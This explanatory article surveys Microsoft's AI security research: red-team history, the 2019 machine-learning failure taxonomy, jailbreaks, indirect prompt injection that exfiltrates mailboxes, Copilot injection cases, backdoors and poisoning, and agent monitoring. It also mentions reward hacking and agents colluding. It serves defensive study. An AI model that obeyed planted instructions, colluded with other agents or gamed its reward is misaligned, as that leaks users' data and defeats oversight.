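# Microsoft's published security research on AI red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

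## What Microsoft's AI security research is and the terms it uses

Microsoft's AI security research consists of papers, software, threat lists and advice on how people attack AI systems and how to limit the harm. It dates from 2018, when Microsoft set up a team to attack machine-learning systems before outsiders did. The company sells AI assistants under the name Copilot, rents out other firms' models through its cloud platform, Azure, and trains its own models, such as the small Phi family. A flaw in any of these can expose customers' email, documents and accounts, so most of the research treats AI systems as security engineers treat other software that handles valuable data and that strangers can reach.

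### Who does the work

In security, a red team attacks its own organisation's systems using a real intruder's methods and reports what failed. AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an attacker or a careless user would, to find failures before others do. The definition includes careless users because a chatbot can do harm even when nobody intends any. Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose members come from several disciplines, probes AI systems the way an attacker would, but it has a wider remit than an ordinary security team and looks for biased or inaccurate answers as well as leaked data. Susanna Ray, writing on the company's news site, quotes the team's leader, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who calls security, responsible AI and AI safety "different facets of the same coin". "Responsible AI" is Microsoft's label for concerns about harmful content and the treatment of people, as distinct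 from breaches of security. The team's Microsoft documentation page offers outsiders guides to building a red team, a risk assessment for machine-learning engineers and PyRIT, a free toolkit that automates parts of the testing.

The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) receives reports of security flaws in the company's products, rates their severity and publishes them. Vanessa Ho writes in *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* (December 2024) that MSRC also monitors attacks and runs the bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers who report vulnerabilities.

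Microsoft Research is the company's scientific division, and its staff publish mainly academic papers with experiments that others can examine. Ho mentions two lines of work by Microsoft researchers. "Spotlighting" is a set of ways to write prompts that help a model tell genuine instructions from planted ones. In the study of "task drift", researchers compare a model's response to a task with and without an accompanying document, to detect whether the document has changed the task.

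The fourth source is the office of Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, who, unusually for an executive of his rank, publishes attacks himself. He introduced one, the jailbreak that Microsoft later named Skeleton Key, in a talk at the company's Build conference in 2024. The technique worked on several companies' models, and Microsoft shared the finding with other AI providers. Microsoft's cloud hosts many firms' models, so the company has an interest in flaws they share.

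Papers often have authors from more than one unit, and other groups publish too. For example, the Microsoft security blog lists a piece on poisoned training data by the AI Red Team and Microsoft Defender Research, and a paper with the chipmaker Nvidia on the risks of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The Microsoft researchers examine their own employer's products, and Microsoft chooses which findings to release.

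### The layers of an AI product

A customer-service assistant on a shop's website looks like one chatbot to the customer, but it is made of parts from different makers, and each part can fail in its own way.

The trained model, at the bottom, is a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model can predict how a piece of text continues. *AI Red Teaming 101*, a video course from Microsoft's AI Red Team, explains that older AI sorted emails or identified faces in photographs, while a generative model builds its answer by sampling from patterns it learned in training. As a result, the model retains dangerous knowledge from its training text and can produce different outputs from the same input, both of which matter for security.

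The model then goes through safety post-training, which is further training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its underlying knowledge in place. For example, Microsoft (2024) wrote in a June post on its security blog that most models contain instructions for making firebombs, and that filters and other safeguards keep them from the user. A request worded unlike anything in the safety training may therefore still get an answer. In its account of Skeleton Key, Microsoft described a jailbreak as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it will do.

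The shop then adds a system prompt (Microsoft's older posts call it a metaprompt), a set of instructions that the software places before every conversation. It might tell the model to discuss only orders and deliveries. Its weakness is that the model processes it and the customer's message as a single stream of text, and only training inclines the model to give the shop's words more weight.

Filters run outside the model and check its input and output text. Prompt Shields, for instance, is a separate model that Microsoft tuned to detect and block incoming malicious prompts. A filter can miss an attack or block an innocent customer, and the operator has to choose a threshold that balances those errors. In 2024, Microsoft advised choosing the most restrictive setting that suits the application.

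The outermost layer is the product itself, which includes the sign-in system, the records the assistant can search, the tools it can use and the screen where a person sees the result. If the assistant can issue refunds, a bad output can cost money as well as cause offence. Engineers call a system an agent when it uses tools and takes actions over several steps. As Microsoft's products have become agents, more and more of the research has dealt with the product layer.

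A defender who knows which layer failed also knows who can repair it. The shop usually cannot retrain a model it rents. It can rewrite the system prompt, tighten a filter or remove the refund tool, but only removing the tool works whatever the model outputs.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to do something its safety training or its operator forbids. The attacker is the user, as in Ho's example of a customer who coaxes a customer-service tool into producing offensive content. The term comes from smartphones, whose owners removed the manufacturer's restrictions.

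In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in data that a model will read later, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them while working for an innocent user. For example, a job applicant might hide a line of white text in a résumé telling any AI screening tool to rank it first. The recruiter, who asked for a fair ranking, sees nothing odd on the page and gets a distorted list. Microsoft also calls this cross-prompt injection, or XPIA for short.

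Jailbreaks are better known, but Ho considers indirect attacks the greater risk because they can give an outsider access to privileged information. In an April 2024 post, Microsoft described how this could happen. A user asks an assistant to summarise a message that contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them, searching the user's mailbox for sensitive emails and passing them to the sender. The sender never logs in, because the assistant searches with the user's credentials and the mail system treats the request as authorised.

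Ken Archer, a responsible AI product manager at Microsoft whom Ho interviewed, says the weakness arises because language models cannot separate a user's instructions from the material they consult. Conventional software can keep commands and data in different channels, but a language model gets both as text. An assistant that ignored all outside text would be safe from this attack, but it would be of little use for tasks such as email, which require reading text that its owner did not write.

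Microsoft's use of these terms has changed. The June 2024 post treats indirect prompt injection as one of two families of jailbreak. The other is the "classic" kind, in which an authorised person tries to extend their own powers over the system. Six months later Ho used "prompt attack" for the whole class and kept "jailbreak" for direct attacks by the user, the narrower sense defined above. The older grouping made some sense because a planted instruction often has to get past the same safeguards as a typed one. But it obscures who the victim is, and the defences depend on that. A shop can ban an abusive customer, but banning the recruiter would do nothing about the instruction planted in the résumé.

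### Attack success rate

A model's output varies between runs, so one refusal proves little. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated way of counting.

The measured success rate can depend heavily on whether it is counted by attempt or by goal. Suppose testers make ten forbidden requests, try each twenty times, and get ten forbidden answers in all. By attempt, the rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%. By goal, where one success in twenty tries is enough, it is 100% if every request succeeded once and 10% if one request accounts for all ten successes. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is about 64% for twenty tries at 5% each. The rate by goal matters more to an attacker who can retry freely, but a vendor may prefer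 to publish the rate by attempt.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. They may judge the answers themselves or have another model do it, and a lenient judge will count a vague or useless reply as a success. The model answers some requests without any attack, so a success rate is more informative alongside a baseline measured without the attack. For indirect injection, testers usually measure the share of planted instructions that the model carries out.

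A success rate measures how often an attack works, not how much damage it does. A 1% rate may be tolerable for a chatbot that can only talk to the person typing, but it is not for an assistant that reads a company's incoming mail, since an attacker can send a thousand emails.

### Assuming that the model will fail

Microsoft's security framing starts from the damage an attack could do. Its June 2024 post advised a "zero-trust approach" to AI. Under zero trust, an older doctrine from network security, an organization checks every request from a person, device or program, even one already inside the network, allows only the minimum access, and plans as though an intruder has got in. For AI, Microsoft advised assuming that any generative model could be open to jailbreaking and limiting what a successful jailbreak can do. The post compared a model to an eager but inexperienced employee who is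 over-confident, gullible and easily pressed into bending the rules, and whose access a sensible manager would limit.

An investigator working this way asks who gains from a failure and what it damages. In the same post, Microsoft argued that a jailbreak should not be assigned a severity on its own. If a user elicits harmful text that only they see, it is an isolated incident, but the same technique becomes serious when it triggers automated actions or shows content to other people.

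*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025), a paper by Microsoft's AI Red Team, says that the team's work has no end point. In a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, it predicts that prompt injections will follow the same course as the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, which defenders never eliminated but largely brought under control by making attacks harder. In a buffer overflow, an attacker feeds a program more data than it has reserved room for, and the excess can end up running as code. The comparison is apt because prompt injection also turns data into instructions, but the prediction is optimistic. Part of the cure for buffer overflows was hardware that prevents code from running in memory marked as data, and no one has built an equally firm barrier inside a language model. If the prediction comes true, it will probably be because the surrounding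 software supplies the barrier.

Much of Microsoft's work since then has followed that course. In May 2025 it began giving agents built with its tools their own entries in a company's identity directory, so that administrators could control them much as they control staff accounts, according to ITPro's *Microsoft ramps up zero trust capabilities amid agentic AI push*. In October, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) described a design in which an agent on a PC starts with limited permissions, can reach only the files the user shares with it, and can lose that access at any time. A month later Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, named the approach "Agentic Zero Trust" in the company's *Beware of double agents* (2025).

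Microsoft's executives used stronger language about AI models in October 2026. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, wrote on 10 October that companies should assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start (Mijares Torres, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*). Hayete Gallot, now the executive vice president in charge of Microsoft Security, then wrote in a post that "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted", as quoted in Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'*. Frontier models are the most capable ones available.

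Gallot's remedy is the same as in the June 2024 advice, but her reason for it is broader. The 2024 advice assumed that someone was attacking the model, while Gallot also described risks that arise without an attacker. She wrote that training models to attain results often leads to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture, and that agents may collude with other agents even when no one has compromised them. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* discussed her post in light of the recent breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, in which some 700 OpenAI agents took part.

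Gallot's statement also launched a product, so it is partly a sales pitch. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) describes the offer: permissions that cover one approved task and expire with it, a rule that no agent may obtain authority its user lacks, human approval for higher-impact actions, and "Guardian Agents" that watch other agents and recommend or apply containment. Windows Central's writer objected that this amounts to AI policing AI. The objection applies to the guardians, since they are AI systems and Gallot's sentence must cover them too. It is much weaker against fixed permissions, which hold even if a guardian misjudges a case, provided that no guardian can loosen them. But even with fixed permissions, Help Net Security notes, an agent with proper access can read a malicious instruction in a document, and the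 attacker can then misuse whatever the task legitimately allowed.

Alignment research, by contrast, studies what a model is disposed to do, including when nobody is attacking or watching it, and how training might change that. Nadella wrote "Setting aside the hard problem of alignment" before making his case for containment, according to Mint's *Most trustworthy AI system demands least inherent model trust*. Others at Microsoft separate alignment from containment less strictly. Bell listed the two together in 2025, and in September 2026 Microsoft's AI researchers released tenets against engineering models to deceive users or escape human control.

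## 2018–2022: attacks on machine learning and the first list of failure modes

When Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018, the models it attacked were classifiers, which assign a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam". According to *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team at first looked mainly for traditional security flaws and for ways to evade these models by altering an input so that the model gives it the wrong label.

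A classifier is a mathematical function, so an attacker with a copy of it can calculate how the output responds to each part of the input. Take an image *x* whose correct label is *y*. Training adjusts the model to keep a number called the loss, *L*(*x*, *y*), low when the label is right. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would push the loss up. The simplest attack moves every pixel one small step in the harmful direction:

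*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here ε is the size of the step, which the attacker keeps small enough that a person doesn't notice the change. Researchers used this kind of attack to make a model label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar recalls that industry professionals shrugged because they did not think the principle applied to their own systems.

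### The first operations

The best-documented early operation targeted a model that decided which physical machine in Microsoft's cloud should host each piece of software that users asked to run. Hyrum Anderson, then principal architect of the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group, described the exercise at a conference in early 2021, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021). The testers started with valid login details, assuming that a real attacker could get them by phishing. They could read the model's training data and part of the code that collected it, and they used these to build a rough imitation of the model, on which they could experiment without setting off any monitoring on the real service. Eventually they found requests that would make the model put too much work on one machine, denying service to everyone else on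 it.

Siva Kumar says the finding ended doubts inside Microsoft about whether it needed an AI red team. He told Newman (2023), in *Microsoft's AI Red Team Gloriously Leaps from Hiding*, that this was "where the penny dropped for people". Newman reports that the team attacked only an offline version, to avoid affecting customers, but Dark Reading reports that the testers logged in through another account and provisioned real cloud resources.

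In a second exercise, the Azure Red Team used an automated system that kept altering an image to make a new Microsoft product misclassify it, according to PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion*. The product ran AI on devices near the user (at the "edge") rather than in a data centre.

Siva Kumar calls his team the industry's first red team focused on AI, but in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), he, Nyström and colleagues gave that distinction to Facebook. The confusion may be partly over names. MITRE originally credited the cloud exercise to the Azure Red Team and the Azure Trustworthy ML team, while AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, credits it to the Microsoft AI Red Team. In January 2025 Microsoft claimed more cautiously that the team was among the first to cover both security and responsible AI.

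### The 2019 taxonomy

By 2019, researchers had published more than 200 papers in two years on attacks against machine learning, too many for most engineers or lawyers to follow. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, catalogued the known failures. It separates intentional failures, which an adversary causes in order to mislead the system, extract private data or steal the model, from unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe" result without being attacked.

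The catalogue has eleven intentional failures. Most of the examples below come from experiments that its writers cite.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example | Breaks access rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters a query to get a chosen answer | Noise in an X-ray image changes the result from normal to abnormal | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training data | Bad records, at a rate of 8%, change a model's drug doses by 75% for half the patients | No |
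| Model inversion | Recovers private features by querying | Researchers rebuild a recognisable face from a name and access to the model | No |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | An insurer learns that a person's file helped train a clinic's model | No |
| Model stealing | Rebuilds a model from its answers | Researchers copy a credit-risk model with 1,150 queries in ten minutes | No |
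| Reprogramming | Makes a model do a different job | An image classifier ends up counting squares | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Brings the altered input into the real world | Patterned glasses defeat face recognition | No |
| Malicious provider | Recovers a customer's training data | A provider supplies a rigged algorithm, then extracts faces and text | Yes |
| Supply chain | Tampers with a model that others download | A developer builds a doctored image model into an app | Yes |
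| Backdoor | Trains in hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | A sticker makes a stop sign read as a speed limit | Yes |
| Software dependencies | Exploits an ordinary bug in supporting code | A corrupt file triggers a buffer overflow | Yes |

The last column matters most to a lawyer. In seven of the eleven attacks, the adversary needs no special privileges and sends queries or data as any customer would. Computer-crime law largely depends on unauthorised access, so it applies poorly to these attacks. Even where somebody has clearly tampered with a shared model, Siva Kumar and colleagues left open whether the main US hacking statute would apply to that person, whether the site hosting the model had failed in a duty of care, and whether the innocent developer who used it would owe damages.

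One of the six unintentional failures is reward hacking. Another is side effects: a cleaning robot that is rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way. A third is distributional shift, where a system meets conditions that were not in its training. For example, software agents that learned to avoid lava in a simulation failed when researchers moved the lava slightly. The fourth and fifth are failures on natural inputs that happen to be hard and on common corruptions such as fog and changed brightness. The sixth is incomplete testing, where defenders prepare for an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign but overlook the more likely case that the wind has blown it down.

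Sorting failures by intent helps lawyers, who need to know whether somebody meant harm, more than it helps engineers. A model that misreads a foggy photograph may have the same weakness as one that misreads a photograph with deliberately added noise, but the catalogue lists the first failure as unintentional and the second as intentional.

The catalogue was meant to change practice as well as teach. When an early version was tried on teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners, developers and lawyers kept translating the new failures into familiar ones such as data theft. Microsoft then required engineers who build machine-learning systems to consider a list of threats before release, and gave its incident responders a "bug bar" for rating the severity of the flaws. The catalogue prescribes no defences, on the grounds that these depend on the setting. *Key Considerations for the Responsible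 Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a policy document, directs readers to the catalogue's eleven attacks.

### What 28 organisations feared

For the 2020 study, Siva Kumar and colleagues took the same list of attacks to 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. All 28 organisations said that the security of AI mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it and only five claimed a working knowledge of the attacks. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

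The headline finding, that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their systems, needs a small correction. In the detailed results, 22 said they lacked the tools, three said they secured their systems, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The figure of 25 is correct only if those three bodies are counted as lacking the tools. Microsoft repeated the figure when it launched new products, and MITRE made the stronger claim that 25 organisations "did not know how to secure their ML systems". Without the three government bodies, the share is 22 of 25, which is still close to 90%.

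The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt most. Poisoning got ten votes, model stealing six, model inversion and backdoors four each, membership inference three, and ordinary adversarial examples two. These add up to 29 votes from 28 organisations, so the tally contains an error. Nobody chose attacks on the supply chain or software dependencies. Academic researchers had by then written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, such as the panda image altered to fool a classifier, but few practitioners chose them.

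Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning ranked first because people remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and users coordinated to feed it abuse. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours, according to MITRE's *Case Studies Page*. A financial technology firm in the study cited Tay when explaining why it worried about its own recommendations to customers.

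The sample is small and leans towards organisations with reason to care about security, because it included ten cybersecurity firms and no start-ups. If anything, that bias makes the lack of tools more striking. A later interview study with 72 participants also found low awareness of these threats, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026).

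Some security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already hardened against attack, and firms that rented models from providers such as Microsoft expected the provider to secure them. Microsoft researchers proposed extending the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of checks the company created after it halted new software work for two months in 2002 to fix security bugs. They wanted public identifiers for flaws in models, red teaming before release, and a way to patch models. Patching looked hardest. Microsoft could switch off its Tay chatbot, but a company cannot easily recall a model that runs on customers' devices, and nobody knew how to show that a repaired model had lost its weakness and still worked as well as before.

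### The threat matrix and Counterfit

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked for a searchable collection of attacks, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of how intruders behave that security analysts use widely. In October 2020, eight months after the study appeared, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with eleven partners, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains that the matrix uses ATT&CK's layout so that analysts would not have to learn a new one.

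The matrix lists an attacker's goals at each stage, called tactics, and under each goal the techniques for reaching it. An analyst can use it to work out what an intruder must have done earlier and where a log might show it. The cloud exercise fits this layout well because it combined ordinary intrusion, such as finding a valid account and taking data, with steps specific to machine learning. Microsoft reported the same mixture among attackers generally, and added that they usually steal a model to help them evade it, which they can practise in private on the copy.

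Microsoft and MITRE said they had vetted every entry as effective against working systems. They offered less evidence of actual crime. Microsoft reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years but gave no count. Of the eleven incidents on MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, two were Microsoft's own exercises and one was MITRE's.

In 2021 MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. The September 2025 release held 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). It added techniques against agents and began to grade each technique by the strength of the evidence that anyone has used it. The grades partly answer the complaint about exercises, since readers can now tell laboratory results from techniques with stronger evidence. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026)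 reports at least 45 more techniques and sub-techniques, including some for agents and language models. EC-Council, a security training body, more recently counted 170 techniques and 57 case studies, though the technique count probably includes sub-techniques.

Counterfit automated some of the attacks in the matrix. It began as a set of scripts, each written to attack one Microsoft model, and became a general command-line tool. Microsoft released it for free in May 2021, though the company's later histories say 2020. Most of its attacks were not new. It gave two existing attack libraries a common interface, so security testers could run published attacks without understanding the algorithms. The AI Red Team used it to run techniques from the matrix against Microsoft's live services, and repeated the same scan after each repair to measure progress.

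The first version of Counterfit offered only evasion attacks. By December 2021 Microsoft had added model inversion, membership inference and model extraction, according to *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021). In the same post, Microsoft introduced a risk assessment covering data collection, training, deployment and recovery, and warned that relying on academic adversarial machine learning "oversimplifies the problem in practice".

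### What carried over to generative models

In 2022, before ChatGPT's public release, the team got access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Siva Kumar says in his SC Media account that the team's tools, taxonomy and processes stopped working and that "we had to start all over again".

He does not say exactly what broke, but the design of Counterfit suggests some of it. Attacks that evade a classifier are easy to score because the label either changes or does not, whereas a chatbot's reply has no single correct label. The gradient method also became less useful. It takes a lot of computation and usually needs full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not allow. Siva Kumar's team searched the forums where people trade jailbreaks and found many handwritten role-play instructions but none of the machine-generated strings that gradient methods produce. For generative models, Microsoft replaced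 Counterfit's approach with PyRIT.

Some of the earlier work carried over. The team still attacks the whole system and maps its attacks to ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can. The 2019 point about access also still holds, because a jailbreak is another attack in which somebody uses the service as any customer would. Microsoft later wrote a separate taxonomy for agents, but backdoors and tampered downloads remain problems for anyone who uses an open-weight model.

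The biggest gap in the early work was harmful content. While Siva Kumar's group looked for security flaws, Forough Poursabzi led Microsoft researchers who studied whether generative systems could hurt people, with or without an attacker. According to Ray, in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, the two groups merged and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. The 2019 catalogue was of little use to them because its only offensive chatbot was Tay, listed under poisoning, and it had no clear category for a teenager who gets a chatbot to produce abuse just by talking to it.

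## From 2023: which AI flaws Microsoft counts as vulnerabilities, and how severe

Software companies usually have more reported bugs than their engineers can fix, so they rank them. MSRC uses four ranks: critical, important, moderate and low. Microsoft always prioritizes critical and important flaws in its online services. For Windows, the rank helps decide whether customers get a security patch or have to wait for the next version, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft publishes Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*. The other test for Windows is whether the flaw breaks a security boundary, a separation that the maker promises to enforce between more and less trusted parts of a system, such as two users' accounts.

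Microsoft ranks flaws by what an attacker can achieve with them, and calls its list of conditions for each rank a bug bar. On Windows, if an attacker can do something worse by combining a flaw with a feature that works as designed, Microsoft rates the flaw by that worse result. Extending this system to AI was difficult because a chatbot can produce results that older bug bars did not need to cover, such as a false summary or an abusive reply.

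### The bug bar of 2019 and the classification of 2023

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote Microsoft's first bug bar for machine learning as a supplement to its existing one. It rearranged the deliberate attacks in the 2019 taxonomy into nine threats, with examples to help people sorting bug reports recognise them. In one, an attacker submits a legitimate antivirus program as malware until a model learns to block it. In another, trolls misuse certain words until an AI moderator bans the words, which shuts out users whose names match. Marshall and colleagues left out accidental failures because the supplement was for cases that would lead to a security incident or a fix. They also noted that an attacker who alters an input may gain no access to anything and may only make the model worse at its job, for instance so that it lets a malicious file through.

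In August 2023 MSRC published the Microsoft Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems, which applies to all kinds of AI, not just language models. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced three new categories.

Inference manipulation means changing a model's answer to a particular request without changing the model. The category included altered inputs that fool classifiers and "command injection", in which an attacker gives the model instructions through text, images or anything else it reads. Microsoft would count a planted instruction that set the model a completely different task as a vulnerability, but not an irrelevant remark in a web page.

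Model manipulation meant tampering with the data, code or settings during training. The reporter had to show that the damage lasted into the finished model, for example that a backdoor still worked when triggered.

Inferential information disclosure means working out private facts from a model's answers. The older bug bars already covered copying a model's trained parameters (its weights) from a badly configured storage account. The new category covered attacks that only query the model, such as model stealing and membership inference, both listed in the 2019 taxonomy.

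For both kinds of manipulation, Microsoft treated a report as out of scope if only the attacker was affected. Andrew Paverd of Microsoft explained the reasoning on The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* (2024), when the host asked about the screenshots people post of odd things they have made chatbots say. Paverd replied that the bug bar is based on what an injected prompt lets somebody do, such as harm other users.

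### The version now in force

Microsoft has since renamed the document *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* and changed much of it, including removing the model manipulation category. It also removed the category from its *Copilot Bounty Program* on 16 September 2025 to match the classification, according to the program's revision history. Altering a stored model still counts as tampering under the older rules, but it is less clear how Microsoft would now classify planting bad data on a public website for a model to learn from.

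Microsoft now calls command injection "prompt injection" and applies a stricter test for it. In 2023 the test was whether the injected instruction substantially changed the model's behaviour, and Microsoft now requires "a specific security impact". It rates the flaw critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything (a zero-click attack). It rates the flaw important if the user has to click something. The severity table also lists attacks that can only influence or manipulate the output, but in June 2026 it gave them no rating.

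Microsoft applies the same conditions to altered inputs, but the conditions fit them badly. A file that evades a malware filter does not by itself steal anyone's data, so many of the classifier attacks that the AI Red Team was set up to study would probably fall in the row with no severity rank.

For private information, the severity depends on how sensitive the information is. Microsoft classifies the data the same way in its bug bar for online services.

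| What the attacker works out | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sensitive property of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's design or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
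| What other users typed | Important | Low | Low |

These ranks apply only if the attacker can be confident enough in the inference. Microsoft ranks a confidential model above customers' confidential messages, which is odd for a scheme meant to protect customers. However, a flaw that let an attacker get those messages through zero-click prompt injection would still be rated critical.

In 2023 Microsoft listed extracting a system prompt as a type of vulnerability. It now excludes such extraction outright, so an operator who puts a password in a system prompt cannot expect MSRC to treat the leak as a flaw in the model.

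The biggest addition is a list of eleven kinds of "content-related issues", including hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, election falsehoods and help with chemical or biological weapons. Microsoft decides whether each report is in scope for investigation but does not rate its severity. It considers the depth of the answer, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user was interacting with the model. It concentrates on finished services rather than experimental ones. MSRC does not accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to other channels.

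### Three cases under the rules

If a user got Copilot to swear in a private session, the 2023 rules treated this as out of scope because nobody else saw the reply. The current rules class it as a content issue, under "inappropriate language", which MSRC may or may not investigate. Either way it is not a vulnerability, because the user has taken nothing and harmed nobody else.

Suppose a document contains hidden instructions that change a summary Copilot writes for somebody else. This would have been a vulnerability in 2023, when Microsoft gave a manipulated response higher severity if other users saw it or if somebody used it to make decisions affecting them. Under the present rules, the case falls in the row with no rank, because the attacker has injected a prompt but stolen no data, and Copilot has done only what the user asked, though badly.

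Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated a case of this kind in 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026), his planted file made Copilot halve every financial figure in a draft report and copy the hidden instructions into it. When he used only that report as a source for the next quarter's draft, Copilot halved those figures as well. A person has to start a new Copilot task for each step, so iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* goes too far in describing the attack as self-propagating. Måløy could argue that writing hidden text into a colleague's file is a privileged action on the colleague's behalf, and Microsoft could answer that the colleague asked Copilot to write the file.

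Finally, an email could make an assistant search a mailbox and send out what it finds, even if the owner never opens the message. This flaw is critical because the owner's data leaves without any action on their part. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Aim Security found such a flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot.

If the owner had to click a link, the flaw should be rated only important, but MSRC calls the table a guideline and also considers how easy the attack is. One flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot needed user interaction and was rated important, as expected (STAR Labs, a security firm, 2026). But STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21521* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot for Word that Microsoft rated critical even though it also needed user interaction. The two flaws had similar scores on the industry's Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), 7.1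 and 7.4 out of 10, but damage from the critical one could spread beyond the component that contained it. Microsoft also gave its top rating to SearchLeak, in which one click on a link made Copilot search the victim's email and pass data to the attacker, according to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*.

### What the bounties pay

Miyashita (2023), of MSRC, announced Microsoft's first AI bounty in October 2023, for the chatbot in its Bing search engine. At launch, payments ranged from $2,000 to $15,000, according to SecurityWeek, and Microsoft welcomed reports that revealed Bing's internal workings and prompts. It has since stopped paying for attacks that leak a system prompt.

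Microsoft uses the severity rank, together with the type of flaw and the quality of the report, to set the payment. The top sums for inference manipulation, the category that includes prompt injection, have changed a good deal:

| Bounty | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, December 2024 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Consumer Copilot, May 2026 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
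| Microsoft 365 Copilot, February to March 2026 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

The December 2024 sums come from Microsoft's bounty page of that month, when the model-manipulation category still existed and paid the same. Microsoft (2025) then began paying up to $5,000 for moderate flaws in its consumer Copilot products, because even these could affect security and reliability. By May 2026 Microsoft still offered a maximum of $30,000, but only for familiar software flaws that let an attacker run code. A prompt injection that leaks data might earn more than the amount in the table, since Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for and offers up to $12,000 for information disclosure in consumer Copilot. Even so, the maximum for a critical flaw reported purely as inference manipulation had fallen by nearly three-quarters in under eighteen months.

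The bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads company email and files, was much narrower. It ran for thirty days and paid only participants in Microsoft's Zero Day Quest hacking event. Other researchers could still report flaws and might qualify for a standard award.

Both programmes exclude prompt injections that affect only the attacker. They also exclude content issues, which researchers can report separately as "AI derived harm", and patterns of vulnerability for which Microsoft is already "actively investigating broad mitigations". The last exclusion could cover a lot of prompt injection, since the industry is still looking for a broad mitigation. Microsoft has reason not to pay for every rewording of a known attack, but the exclusion also gives researchers less incentive to check whether the latest fix worked.

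### Researchers who disagree

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell published four reports about Copilot that Microsoft had closed as not qualifying as security vulnerabilities. One concerned prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, according to the security company TecnetOne. The personal blog HackingPassion also describes a way to bypass the limits on which files users could upload, and commands that ran inside Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever runs in it.

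Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), which summarises reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer, gives Microsoft's reasons for putting reports like these out of scope. The company said that the reported issue may cross no security boundary, affect only the environment of the person who made the request, or reveal only low-privilege information.

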